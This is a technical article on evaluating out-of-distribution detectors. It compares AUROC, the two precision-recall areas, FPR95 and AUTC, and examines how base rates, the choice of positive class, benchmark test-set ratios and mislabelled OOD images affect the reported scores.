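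Van Calster and colleagues do not think that a high AUROC makes a model useful. Usefulness depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which they would account for through the decision threshold. For a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. They recommend reporting AUROC with a plot comparing predicted with observed risks, the distribution of predictions in each class, and a measure such as net benefit that includes the harm from errors.

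*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas. It aims to find as many positives as possible while keeping the share of false detections below a set limit. AUROC cannot ensure this, because a low false positive rate may still produce many false detections. AUPR reverses the problem by fixing the recall and measuring what share of the detections are false. The paper therefore uses another area, built from the highest recall achievable at each permitted share of false detections.

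*Beyond Churn* (2026) studies bank customers who move their money elsewhere. Because staff can look at only the customers with the highest risk scores, the study reports precision among the top 1% of customers and the share of all outflows that the top 5% account for, as well as AUPR. An OOD detector that sends flagged inputs to a human reviewer has the same constraint. If the reviewer can check 100 inputs a day, precision among the 100 highest-scored inputs is easier to act on than AUPR, which averages precision over all levels of recall, provided the test set has a realistic share of OOD inputs.

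### When each area fits

McDermott and colleagues do not advise against reporting both areas. Their recommendations are about which one to rely on when choosing a model.

| Situation | Area they recommend | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing models with no particular use in mind | AUROC | no error is known to matter more than another |
| Missed positives are very costly, as in cancer screening | AUROC | the threshold will be low, so errors near the top change little |
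| Sharing scarce resources fairly between groups | AUROC | AUPR can favour groups with more positives |
| False alarms are very costly and fairness between groups is not at issue, as in choosing molecules for expensive tests | AUPR | only the highest-scoring candidates matter |

The advice on screening is weaker than the rest because, if the errors that matter are those at low scores, AUROC only gives them the same weight as other errors. FPR95 with OOD as the positive class directly measures the false alarms at high recall.

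The recommendation on fairness rests on a third theorem. If a model's scores are accurate probabilities for one group, and positives become very rare in that group, the ranking mistake whose correction would raise AUPR most will almost certainly involve two members of the other group. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose the changes that most improved either AUPR or AUROC for the groups combined. Choosing by AUPR favoured the group with more positives, and when each change was a random reshuffling of nearby ranks, the other group's AUROC fell. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups.

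The effect was milder on real data. Across four datasets on income, criminal justice, law school and hospital records, AUPR favoured the group with more positives more strongly as the difference in base rates grew (rank correlation 0.905), but the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. The theorem also assumes perfect probabilities for one group, which real models rarely provide.

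Most benchmark comparisons of OOD detectors belong in the first row of the table, because nobody has specified how harmful a missed OOD input or a false alarm would be. The experimenter also chooses the base rate, so a benchmark AUPR does not describe performance at any particular application's anomaly rate. For a detector with a known use, AUPR is a better guide than ROC area if anomalies are rare, the test set reflects how rare they are, and people will act only on the highest-scoring inputs. If the detector has to catch nearly every anomaly, rarity alone is not a reason to prefer AUPR.

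### A reversal in published results

Choosing between ROC area and precision-recall area can change which OOD detector looks better. Hendrycks and colleagues compared MSP with the confidence branch, an extra output trained on ID data to estimate the network's confidence. Both detectors used the same network. OOD was the positive class, with one OOD example for every five ID examples. The values are percentages averaged over several OOD datasets.

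| ID data | AUROC: MSP | AUROC: branch | AUPR: MSP | AUPR: branch | FPR95: MSP | FPR95: branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.4 | 86.9 | 51.9 | 48.6 | 49.3 | 38.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 44.4 | 55.6 | 47.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 65.3 | 63.4 | 30.3 | 25.7 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the confidence branch has the higher AUROC but MSP has the higher AUPR. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the branch improves on MSP. It does so on AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 for CIFAR-100, but only on AUROC and FPR95 for CIFAR-10, and on none of the three for Tiny ImageNet.

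FPR95 may explain why the two areas disagree on CIFAR-10. To catch 95% of OOD images, MSP wrongly flags 493 of every 1,000 ID images on average, and the branch flags 387. The branch is better at high recall, but MSP's higher AUPR suggests fewer ID images among its highest scores. A user who wants to miss few OOD images would choose the branch, and one who can inspect only the most suspicious images would probably choose MSP.

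The two ROC curves might not cross on any single OOD dataset, even though the averaged areas disagree. The branch could dominate on some datasets, with large gains in AUROC and small ones in AUPR, while MSP dominates on others, with small gains in AUROC and large ones in AUPR. AUROC and AUPR would then favor the same detector on each dataset, but their averages could favor different detectors. Results for each OOD dataset would settle the question.

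### How hard is it to set a threshold?

AUROC and AUPR depend only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk of cancer by 100 would leave both areas unchanged, but doctors using a fixed threshold would then advise against advanced surgery even for patients at extremely high risk. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues similarly object that neither area measures how sensitive an OOD detector is to the choice of threshold.

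They illustrate it with two imaginary detectors for CIFAR-10 images against photographs of house numbers. OOD is the positive class except for AUPR-In.

| Measure (%) | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| AUPR-In | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| AUPR-Out | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| FPR95 (lower is better) | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| AUTC (lower is better) | 20.9 | 27.1 |

Model 2 is better on all the standard measures. But Model 1 leaves a clearer gap between most ID scores and most OOD scores, so a user could move its threshold further without losing much performance. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that Model 1 may therefore be preferable in practice.

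The last row shows their proposed measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1. They plot the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of OOD examples the detector misses) at every threshold in that range. AUTC is the average of the areas under these two curves. It is 0 for a detector that gives every ID example a score of 0 and every OOD example a score of 1, and 0.5 for an uninformative detector.

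AUTC has a simpler form. The area under the false positive curve is the mean ID score, because the average of a number between 0 and 1 equals the integral of the chance that it exceeds each threshold. In the same way, the area under the false negative curve is one minus the mean OOD score. Therefore

AUTC = (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score) / 2

The mean scores of the two classes are 0.58 apart for Model 1 and 0.46 apart for Model 2.

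This form also shows that rescaling the scores changes AUTC, a weakness that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a detector gives all ID inputs a score of 0.4 and all OOD inputs a score of 0.6, so its AUTC is 0.4. Stretching the scores so that 0.4 becomes 0 and 0.6 becomes 1 lowers AUTC to 0, but the detector separates ID from OOD inputs no better than before. If the user sets the threshold at the score that 95% of ID examples do not exceed, the threshold moves with the scores and no decision changes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether a wider gap between scores makes detection more robust on new data.

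Their objection to how benchmarks set thresholds applies whatever the scale of the scores. When OOD is the positive class, FPR95 uses a different threshold for each OOD dataset, chosen to catch 95% of that dataset. But a deployed detector needs a single threshold for all kinds of OOD input, including kinds its developers have not seen.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN and SNGP, a detector that uses an input's distance from the training data, each with one fixed threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. ODIN missed 4% of Tiny ImageNet images but 51% of house numbers, while SNGP missed 14% and 5%, respectively. It would be hard to guess ODIN's miss rate on house numbers from its AUROC there, which was 89.9%. They recommend choosing the threshold from ID data, or from a separate OOD dataset that plays no part in the final test, and keeping it the same for every OOD dataset.

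## Which class should count as positive?

Most of the examples so far treat OOD as the positive class, as AUPR-Out does, so recall and precision describe the detector's alarms. AUPR-In treats ID as the positive class, so recall is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, and precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID.

### Swapping the classes

To swap the classes, an experimenter labels the ID examples positive and multiplies every score by −1, so that a higher score means an input is more likely to be ID. AUROC stays the same because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, negating two scores reverses their order, so each pair that was ranked correctly before the swap is still ranked correctly after it. The base rate goes from π to 1 − π, and AUPR changes.

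The ten-example ranking O I O I I O I I I I becomes I I I I O I I O I O. The ID examples are at ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9, so average precision is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 5/6 + 6/7 + 7/9) / 7 = 0.92.

With OOD as the positive class, the precision-recall area was 0.72. Making ID the positive class raises the area, but the detector has not improved, and its AUROC is still 0.81. Random orderings of these ten examples average an area of 0.45 with OOD positive and 0.76 with ID positive, so the chance level rose by more than the score did.

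The difference can be much larger in published results. These are two of Hendrycks and Gimpel's results for MSP, in percent, with chance levels in brackets.

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC | AUPR-In | AUPR-Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| six subjects of Reuters news | two other subjects | 92 | 100 (95) | 56 (4.5) |
| handwritten digits | three image sets and two kinds of noise, pooled | 91 | 76 (20) | 98 (80) |

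On Reuters, MSP looks perfect by AUPR-In and mediocre by AUPR-Out. Fewer than one story in twenty is OOD, so almost everything any detector accepts is ID. By the formula for the minimum AUPR, even a detector that ranked every OOD story as more ordinary than every ID story would have an AUPR-In of about 85%. On the digits, most examples are OOD, and AUPR-Out is high instead.

The positive class for AUPR-In may also exclude some ID examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe it in one place as all ID test examples and in another as only those the classifier labelled correctly. Their chance levels fit the second description. Against Gaussian noise, chance AUPR-In is 49% for CIFAR-10 but 43% for CIFAR-100. Both datasets have 10,000 test images, but the classifiers mislabelled 5% of the images in CIFAR-10 and 21% in CIFAR-100. Leaving out mislabelled images makes detection easier, because those images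 tend to have a low MSP and so look like OOD inputs.

### A balanced test set still leaves a choice

The choice of positive class matters even with equal numbers of ID and OOD examples, when both areas have a chance level of 0.5, because swapping the classes also changes the shape of the ROC curve. The new recall is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, 1 − FPR, and the new false positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts, 1 − TPR. Each point (FPR, TPR) therefore moves to (1 − TPR, 1 − FPR), which reflects the curve in the diagonal from the upper left corner to the lower right.

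The reflection turns detector A, whose curve is FPR = TPR¹⁹, into detector B. Replacing FPR with 1 − TPR and TPR with 1 − FPR gives 1 − TPR = (1 − FPR)¹⁹, which is B's curve. If the shares of ID and OOD examples were exchanged, B's AUPR-Out would therefore equal A's original AUPR-In, and A's AUPR-Out would equal B's original AUPR-In.

| Share of OOD examples | AUPR-Out: A | AUPR-Out: B | AUPR-In: A | AUPR-In: B |
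|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1/6 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.984 | 0.990 |
| 1/100 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.9992 | 0.9995 |

On the balanced test set, A has a higher AUPR-Out than B, mainly because it gives very few ID inputs a high OOD score. B has a higher AUPR-In by the same margin, mainly because it gives very few OOD inputs a low OOD score. When OOD examples are rare, B still has the higher AUPR-In, but both values round to 99.9% at one decimal place.

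If one detector's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, this remains true after the reflection. By Davis and Goadrich's result, the first detector's AUPR-In and AUPR-Out are therefore both at least as large as the second's. The two areas can rank a pair of detectors in opposite orders only if the detectors' ROC curves cross.

Changing the positive class can reverse the ranking of two detectors in practice on nearly balanced data. Liang and colleagues compared ODIN with MSP on one network, using CIFAR-10 as the ID data and resized TinyImageNet images as the OOD data. ODIN had the higher AUPR-Out, 93.6% against 89.9%, but the lower AUPR-In, 89.0% against 89.7%. The ranking also reverses with iSUN, a set of scene photographs, as the OOD data. This is probably because ODIN places fewer ID images among the inputs it ranks most likely to be OOD, while MSP places slightly fewer OOD images among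 those it ranks most likely to be ID.

### Conventions in papers and software

Researchers have not settled on one convention. Liang and colleagues call ID images positive but report both AUPR-In and AUPR-Out. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the confidence branch, does the same. Hendrycks and colleagues make OOD the positive class in their work on Outlier Exposure, which trains detectors on an additional set of outliers, so their AUPR is AUPR-Out.

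Later papers follow both examples. *Average of Pruning* (2023) says AUPR typically treats ID samples as positive, and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also defines it with ID as the positive class. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats ID as positive for AUROC and FPR95, but its "AUPR" column contains AUPR-Out, chosen to complement AUROC. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) says AUPR focuses on the positive class but doesn't specify which class that is.

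When the convention is unclear, values that measure different things can end up in the same column. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) states that ID is the positive class. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and SVHN house numbers as the OOD data, it reports an AUROC of 52.3% and an AUPR of 74.5% for one weak detector. If the evaluation used the full test sets, which have 10,000 and 26,032 images, ID images make up 28% of the total. A detector with that AUROC could then have an AUPR-In of at most 63%, which it would reach by ranking 52.3% of ID images above every OOD image and the rest below. The reported 74.5% fits AUPR-Out, whose chance level would be 72%.

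The same table includes results that Mühlematter and colleagues took from another paper for the Split-Ensemble detector, with an AUROC of 81.2% and an AUPR of 69.9%. As an AUPR-Out, 69.9% would be below chance, which would make no sense with such a high AUROC, so it is probably AUPR-In. If so, comparing it with the 95.2% for their own method, LoRA-Ensemble, reveals little about which detector is better. The choice of positive class doesn't affect the comparison of AUROC values, 81.2% and 89.9%.

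Software libraries also differ in which class they treat as positive. The OOD-detection library pytorch-ood treats OOD as positive for AUROC and FPR95 (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*). It also computes both precision-recall areas, swapping the labels and negating the scores for AUPR-In. Another library, detectors, treats ID as positive for FPR95. For AUPR-Out, its published code swaps the labels but appears to leave the scores unchanged, which would put the OOD examples that the detector rates most likely to be OOD at the bottom of the ranking. This mistake would generally give better detectors a lower AUPR-Out. On the ten-example ranking, it would give an average precision of (1/5 + 2/8 + 3/10) / 3, or 0.25, instead of 0.72.

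### Two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 measures missed OOD inputs when ID is the positive class, as in Liang et al., and false alarms on ID inputs when OOD is positive, as in Hendrycks et al.

| Positive class | Threshold | FPR95 counts | Ten-example ranking | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | accepts 95% of ID inputs | OOD inputs accepted | 67% | 15% | 38% |
| OOD | flags 95% of OOD inputs | ID inputs flagged | 43% | 38% | 15% |

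(With only ten examples, reaching 95% means accepting all seven ID examples or flagging all three OOD examples.)

The two versions of FPR95 use different points on the same ROC curve. Detector A does better when false alarms must be few, and detector B does better when few OOD inputs may be missed, so A scores better on both AUPR-Out and FPR95 with ID as the positive class. If a paper already reports AUPR-Out, FPR95 with OOD as the positive class adds more information than the ID version because it measures performance at the other end of the ranking.

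*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) treats ID as the positive class, while Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, treat OOD as positive. FPR95 can even refer to opposite errors for the same detector. The 2018 paper that introduced the confidence branch follows Liang and colleagues in counting OOD images accepted as ID, but Hendrycks and colleagues count ID images flagged as OOD when they compare the branch with MSP.

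The term "false alarm" adds to the confusion. Lu and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of OOD samples that a detector classifies as ID, but they also describe it as showing a model's "propensity for false alarms". If an alarm means that the detector has flagged an input as OOD, the samples FPR95 counts are missed detections, and a false alarm is an ID input that the detector flags.

With ID as the positive class, FPR95 can be computed with a single threshold for every OOD dataset, but not every paper does this. Liang and colleagues tune ODIN on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset, so its scores, and therefore its threshold, can differ between OOD datasets.

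### Alarms or accepted inputs?

AUPR-Out is about whether alarms are real, and AUPR-In is about whether accepted inputs are safe to treat as ID. The precision of accepted inputs has a formula much like the one for alarms. With π, TPR and FPR still defined for OOD as the positive class,

precision of accepted inputs = (1 − π)(1 − FPR) / ((1 − π)(1 − FPR) + π(1 − TPR)).

The threshold from the earlier example, which catches 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs, gives these values.

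| Share of OOD inputs | Alarms that are real | Accepted inputs that are ID |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1/6 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| 1/100 | 0.15 | 0.999 |

In the last row, most alarms are false, but only about one accepted input in a thousand is OOD, compared with one in a hundred without a detector. Whether this detector is good enough depends on what happens to the inputs it flags and the inputs it accepts.

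The case for making OOD the positive class is strongest when each alarm uses a limited resource. Hendrycks and colleagues describe detectors that pass unusual examples to a person or switch to a more cautious fallback policy. If 85% of alarms are false, the reviewer spends most of their time on ordinary inputs, or the system falls back far more often than it needs to. AUPR-Out drops sharply when a detector has this problem, while AUPR-In barely changes if OOD inputs are rare.

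ID makes more sense as the positive class when a system acts on accepted inputs without further checks. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) give the example of a self-driving car whose classifier confidently labels a deer as a car. They call AUPR-In central because it shows how well the detector identifies ID inputs. AUPR-In gives the most weight to OOD inputs with very low OOD scores, which get past almost any threshold.

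In one experiment, the choice of positive class affects which of two detectors looks better. The network was trained on images of road users, and the OOD data came from ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. One detector used the softmax probability, and the other used cosine similarity, which compares the direction of the network's output for an image with that of the average output for the predicted class. The values are percentages.

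| ID data | AUPR-In: softmax | AUPR-In: cosine | AUPR-Out: softmax | AUPR-Out: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 79.0 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 90.3 |
| nuScenes | 75.0 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 87.9 |

Nitsch and colleagues favour cosine similarity, which has a large advantage on AUPR-In but loses on AUPR-Out for both datasets. They suggest that its lower AUPR-Out on KITTI may come from ImageNet images that show cars or other road users and so are not really OOD. This explanation is doubtful, because a good detector would give such images low OOD scores, and labelling an ordinary-looking image as OOD usually lowers AUPR-In more than AUPR-Out. More likely, cosine similarity gives high OOD scores to more of the in-distribution road users, which would cause more false alarms at strict thresholds.

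AUPR-In is also an imperfect measure of safety. It averages over every level of ID recall, including thresholds that few users would choose because the detector rejects most ID inputs. When OOD inputs are rare, it is close to 1 for almost any detector. If the concern is OOD inputs that get through, the share accepted at the planned threshold is easier to act on. FPR95 with ID as the positive class gives this share when the plan is to accept 95% of ID inputs.

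A general comparison of detectors can report both areas with almost no extra computation, since they use the same scores. A paper with room for only one should usually report the area whose positive class is rarer in the test set, because the other can be close to 1 even for a poor detector. It should also name the positive class, separately for AUPR and FPR95 if the two use different ones, and give the chance level.

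## What ratios do benchmarks use, and can scores be compared across them?

Some OOD detection benchmarks fix one ratio of OOD to ID examples for every pairing, some balance the two classes, and others use each test set whole, so π varies from pairing to pairing.

### Fixed, balanced and whole test sets

In their work on Outlier Exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues use one OOD example for every five ID examples in every test, so with OOD as the positive class, π is 1/6 and chance AUPR is 16.7%. This chance level applies to all their average AUPRs for MSP, which range from 22.9% when the ID data is SST, a set of film reviews, to 91.1% when it is SVHN, a set of house numbers. The drawback of the fixed ratio is that a small ID test set allows few OOD examples. TREC, a collection of questions, has 500 test examples and so allows only 100 OOD examples.

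Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, balance the classes by randomly sampling as many OOD images as there are ID images. When they repeated the draw for seven detectors, no detector's AUPR rank moved by more than one place, and the standard deviation of each score was at most 0.24 percentage points. Retraining the network from a different random seed changed the results far more. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data, the AUPR of a nearest-neighbour detector had a standard deviation of 13.3 points across seeds, and its rank varied between second and last. So subsampling adds little noise when thousands of images remain, although it discards data.

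The third practice is to use whole test sets. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used image benchmark that does this, with OOD as the positive class. The benchmark has 9,000 ID test images for each CIFAR dataset and 45,000 for ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes. ImageNet-200, a subset with 200 of those classes, would have 9,000 if it keeps the same number per class. The last three columns of the table give chance AUPR-Out, in percent, for each choice of ID data.

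| OOD data | OOD images | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the other CIFAR dataset | 10,000 | 53 | | |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7,797 | 46 | | |
| MNIST digits | 10,000 or 70,000 | 53 or 89 | | |
| SVHN house numbers | 26,032 | 74 | | |
| Places365 scenes | 35,195 | 80 | | |
| Textures | 5,640 | 39 | 39 | 11 |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | | 84 | 52 |
| NINCO | 5,879 | | 40 | 12 |
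| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | | 53 | 18 |
| OpenImage-O | 15,869 | | 64 | 26 |

(The counts subtract the images that Zhang and colleagues report removing or setting aside, and otherwise assume whole sets. MNIST has 10,000 test images and 70,000 images in all. The Places365 figure assumes its validation set of 36,500 images.)

Chance AUPR-Out ranges from 11% to at least 84%, and it can differ greatly between benchmarks even for the same OOD images. Zhang and colleagues present ImageNet-200 as a benchmark that takes less compute than ImageNet-1K and allows direct comparison with it, which is true for AUROC but not for AUPR. Detector B, whose ROC curve never changes, would have an AUPR-Out on NINCO of 0.62 in ImageNet-1K and 0.89 in ImageNet-200.

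The benchmark also has a "full-spectrum" version, which adds blurred, redrawn and otherwise altered images of the known classes to the ID test set. The added images are meant to make detection harder, but they also lower π. For ImageNet-1K and NINCO, the 10,000 corrupted images alone would lower chance AUPR-Out from 11.6% to 9.7%, so part of any fall in AUPR comes from the lower π rather than the detector.

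*OpenMIBOOD*, the 2025 collection of medical benchmarks, also uses unequal test sets. Its shifted and OOD datasets are on average 3, 24 or 59 times as large as the ID set, depending on the kind of image. The most unequal group has 427 ID frames from gallbladder surgery, and one of its OOD sets has about 100,000 frames of eye surgery, so chance AUPR-Out is about 99.6%. On that set, a nearest-neighbour detector has an AUROC of 44.3%, which is worse than random, but an AUPR-Out of 99.6%. OOD-RL-Bench, the 2026 reinforcement-learning benchmark, comes closer to balanced classes in its comparisons matched by time step, where chance AUPR is near 50%.

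Because of the imbalance, OpenMIBOOD reports the harmonic mean of AUPR-In and AUPR-Out, which is low if either is low. The nearest-neighbour detector's harmonic mean on eye surgery is 0.7%. Using the harmonic mean stops a useless detector from looking excellent, but the chance level still depends on the ratio. A random detector has an AUPR-Out of π and an AUPR-In of 1 − π, so its harmonic mean is 2π(1 − π), which is 50% on a balanced test set and about 0.8% on the eye-surgery frames.

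### What an average over pairings hides

Papers usually average AUPR over several OOD datasets. If π varies across them, the average depends on how many images each dataset contains and how hard those images are to detect. Dataset size also affects how much each pairing contributes to the difference between two detectors.

The gallbladder benchmark in *OpenMIBOOD* has three near-OOD datasets, all showing surgery. The MDS detector measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, and MDSEns combines such distances from several layers of the network. The values are percentages.

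| OOD data | AUROC: MDSEns | AUROC: MDS | AUPR-Out: MDSEns | AUPR-Out: MDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholec80 | 96.7 | 58.3 | 99.97 | 99.49 |
| EndoSeg15 | 94.8 | 76.4 | 83.0 | 44.7 |
| EndoSeg18 | 99.9 | 94.8 | 99.9 | 96.4 |

On Cholec80, MDSEns is nearly perfect and MDS is not much better than random, but their AUPR-Out differs by only half a point, because the dataset has tens of thousands of frames and chance is therefore already close to 100%. EndoSeg15 has only 120 test images, so chance is 22%, and the gap is 38 points. EndoSeg15 therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of MDSEns's lead in average AUPR-Out, but less than a third of its lead in average AUROC. The signed-rank test is distorted in the same way, because it ranks differences by size.

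### Putting scores on a common scale

Subsampling every pairing to the same ratio is the simplest remedy. It assumes only that the experimenter discards examples at random, but it wastes data, and the smallest dataset limits which ratios are possible.

Reweighting reaches the same ratio without discarding anything. The identity that gives precision from recall, the false positive rate and π works for any target base rate π*, so an experimenter can count each false alarm as w false alarms, where

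w = (OOD examples / ID examples) × (1 − π*)/π*.

The ten-example ranking O I O I I O I I I I has π = 3/10. To compute average precision at π* = 1/6, we weight each in-distribution example by w = 3/7 × 5 ≈ 2.14. Precision at the three OOD examples becomes 1, 2/(2 + 2.14) and 3/(3 + 3 × 2.14), so average precision falls from 0.72 to 0.60.

Reweighting assumes that OOD and ID inputs in use have the same score distributions as those in the test set and differ only in how common they are. It also requires the scores or the ROC curve, because detectors with the same AUPR at one base rate can have different AUPRs at another. Nor can it make up for a shortage of ID examples. With 5,640 Textures images as OOD, 9,000 CIFAR-10 images as ID and a π* of 1/1000, each false alarm counts as 626. If a detector has flagged half of the Textures images and a single CIFAR-10 image, that one image lowers precision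 from 100% to 82%.

A third remedy needs only the published AUPR and π. It subtracts the chance level and rescales the result:

(AUPR − π) / (1 − π)

A random detector then scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1, whatever the ratio, but any other detector's score may still depend on it. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, divide instead of subtracting. Their "lift" is average precision divided by its exact expected value for a random ranking. Its maximum is roughly 1/π, so a perfect detector has a lift of about 10 when a tenth of the examples are anomalies and about 100 when a hundredth are.

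Flach and Kull (2015) propose a different curve in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*. They rescale both precision and recall so that the base rate becomes 0 and a perfect value stays 1:

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) × recall)

This scale suits the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because the F1 gain is the arithmetic mean of precision gain and recall gain. Substituting the precision formula simplifies precision gain to 1 − FPR/TPR, which doesn't depend on π, but recall gain still does. The recall gain axis drops every point with recall below π and stretches the range just above π. When one example in a hundred is OOD, half of the axis covers recall from 1% to about 2%.

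Detectors A and B, with their equal AUROC of 0.95, show how the last two remedies behave.

| Base rate π | AUPR: A | AUPR: B | Chance subtracted: A | Chance subtracted: B | Area under gain curve: A | Area under gain curve: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 1/6 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 1/100 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.999 | 0.95 |

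Subtracting chance shows whether a detector beats a random one, but it does not make pairings with different ratios comparable. B still falls from 0.85 to 0.11 after the subtraction. The area under the gain curve varies much less, and rises as OOD inputs become rarer. A reader who saw only B's 0.95 in the last row would not guess that most of its alarms are false at every threshold. For averaging AUPR over pairings, reweighting to one stated π* is the best of these remedies, provided that π* is not too low for the size of the ID test set.

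### When the share of anomalies changes the detector

Reweighting works for an ordinary OOD detector because the detector is fixed before testing. But in unsupervised anomaly detection, the algorithm fits its model to unlabelled data that include the anomalies, so the proportion of anomalies can change the scores it assigns.

Emmott and colleagues built 25,685 small benchmarks from 19 datasets, dividing each dataset into normal and anomalous points by class or by the value to be predicted. They set the share of anomalies to 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10%, or left it uncontrolled. They also varied how difficult and how clustered the anomalies were, and how many irrelevant features the data had. They then ran eight algorithms on every benchmark.

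Performance fell as anomalies became more common. In a regression on all these factors, raising the share of anomalies from 1% to 10% was associated with a drop in AUROC, for example from 0.75 to 0.65. One explanation is that the algorithms learn to treat frequent anomalies as normal. The share of anomalies also explained more of the variation in results than the choice of algorithm did. Leaving out the share of anomalies lowered the explained variance by 7 percentage points for AUROC and 23 for lift, while leaving out the algorithm lowered it by 5 and 4 points.

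The lift figure exaggerates the effect on the detectors, because the maximum lift falls as anomalies become more common even if the ROC curve stays the same. AUROC doesn't have this problem, but both results are affected by Emmott and colleagues' decision to drop every benchmark on which no algorithm was significantly better than random. With AUROC as the measure, this removed 73% of the benchmarks with 0.1% anomalies and 25% of those with 10%. The remaining benchmarks with rare anomalies are therefore probably the easier ones, which would make rarity look more helpful than it is.

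### Holding out classes instead of adding datasets

Emmott and colleagues drew their anomalies from the same datasets as their normal points. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue for doing the same with images. When the OOD data come from another dataset, a detector can succeed by detecting differences in texture, cropping or image compression, which a useful system should ignore. They report that trivial baselines do reasonably well on such benchmarks. They propose training a classifier on all but one class, testing whether it detects the missing class, and repeating this for every class.

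Holding out classes also fixes the ratio within a dataset. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so one test image in ten is OOD in every round. Ahmed and Courville also propose five subsets of ImageNet, where π depends on the number of classes. π is 1/12 for the subset with twelve kinds of hound and 1/6 for the one with six kinds of spider, so average precision is not directly comparable between subsets. Each round on these subsets has only 50 OOD images and requires training another network.

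They report average precision and omit AUROC, which they call optimistic when normal examples far outnumber anomalies. This is the same disputed claim about rarity, and it fits badly with their assumption that detecting anomalies matters more than avoiding false alarms. That assumption calls for high recall rather than few false alarms among the top-ranked examples. The case for held-out classes does not depend on the measure, and AUROC would work on the same benchmarks.

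### ID images in the OOD test set

Ahmed and Courville also note that Tiny ImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes, so images of these animals are labeled OOD even though they show ID objects. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) measured how common such images are in tests for ImageNet-1K. They inspected 400 random images from each of several OOD datasets and counted those that showed an object from any ImageNet-1K class, even in the background.

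| OOD dataset | Images with an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

These labels distort precision in both directions. With OOD as the positive class, a false alarm on a photograph of an ID object counts as correct, and accepting the photograph counts as a missed detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a flying fox with oranges behind it. A strong network confidently recognised the oranges, an ImageNet class. A weaker one classified the animal as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, so it was credited with detecting an OOD image.

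If 41.6% of SSB-hard images are really ID, even a perfect detector would score below 1. A detector that ranked all the true OOD images first and could not tell the rest from ImageNet test images would have an AUROC of 0.79. At the ratio in OpenOOD v1.5, its AUPR-Out would be 0.86 and its AUPR-In 0.69. Reweighting makes the error in AUPR-Out larger, and the same detector would score 0.71 at a π* of 1/6 and 0.60 at 1/100.

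Bad labels affect some detectors more than others. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with ID objects from their sample of Species and recomputed FPR95, which here measures how many OOD images are accepted as ID. It improved by 25.6% for MSP and 33.2% for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, so the bad labels had hidden part of the second detector's performance. To avoid the problem, they built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that they checked one by one.

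Their strict definition won't suit every use. A wildlife monitoring system, for example, should probably flag a flying fox whatever the background. Ahmed and Courville would judge an image by its foreground object, which would make the flying fox OOD and leave fewer wrong labels in these datasets.

### Choosing a base rate when nobody knows the real one

Emmott and colleagues put the share of anomalies at 0.01% to 1% in most applications, and at about one in 100,000 or one in a million in many security applications. Most experiments they reviewed used 1% to 10%. The ratios in OpenOOD v1.5 are higher still, so an AUPR from that benchmark is a poor guide to how many alarms would be false in practice.

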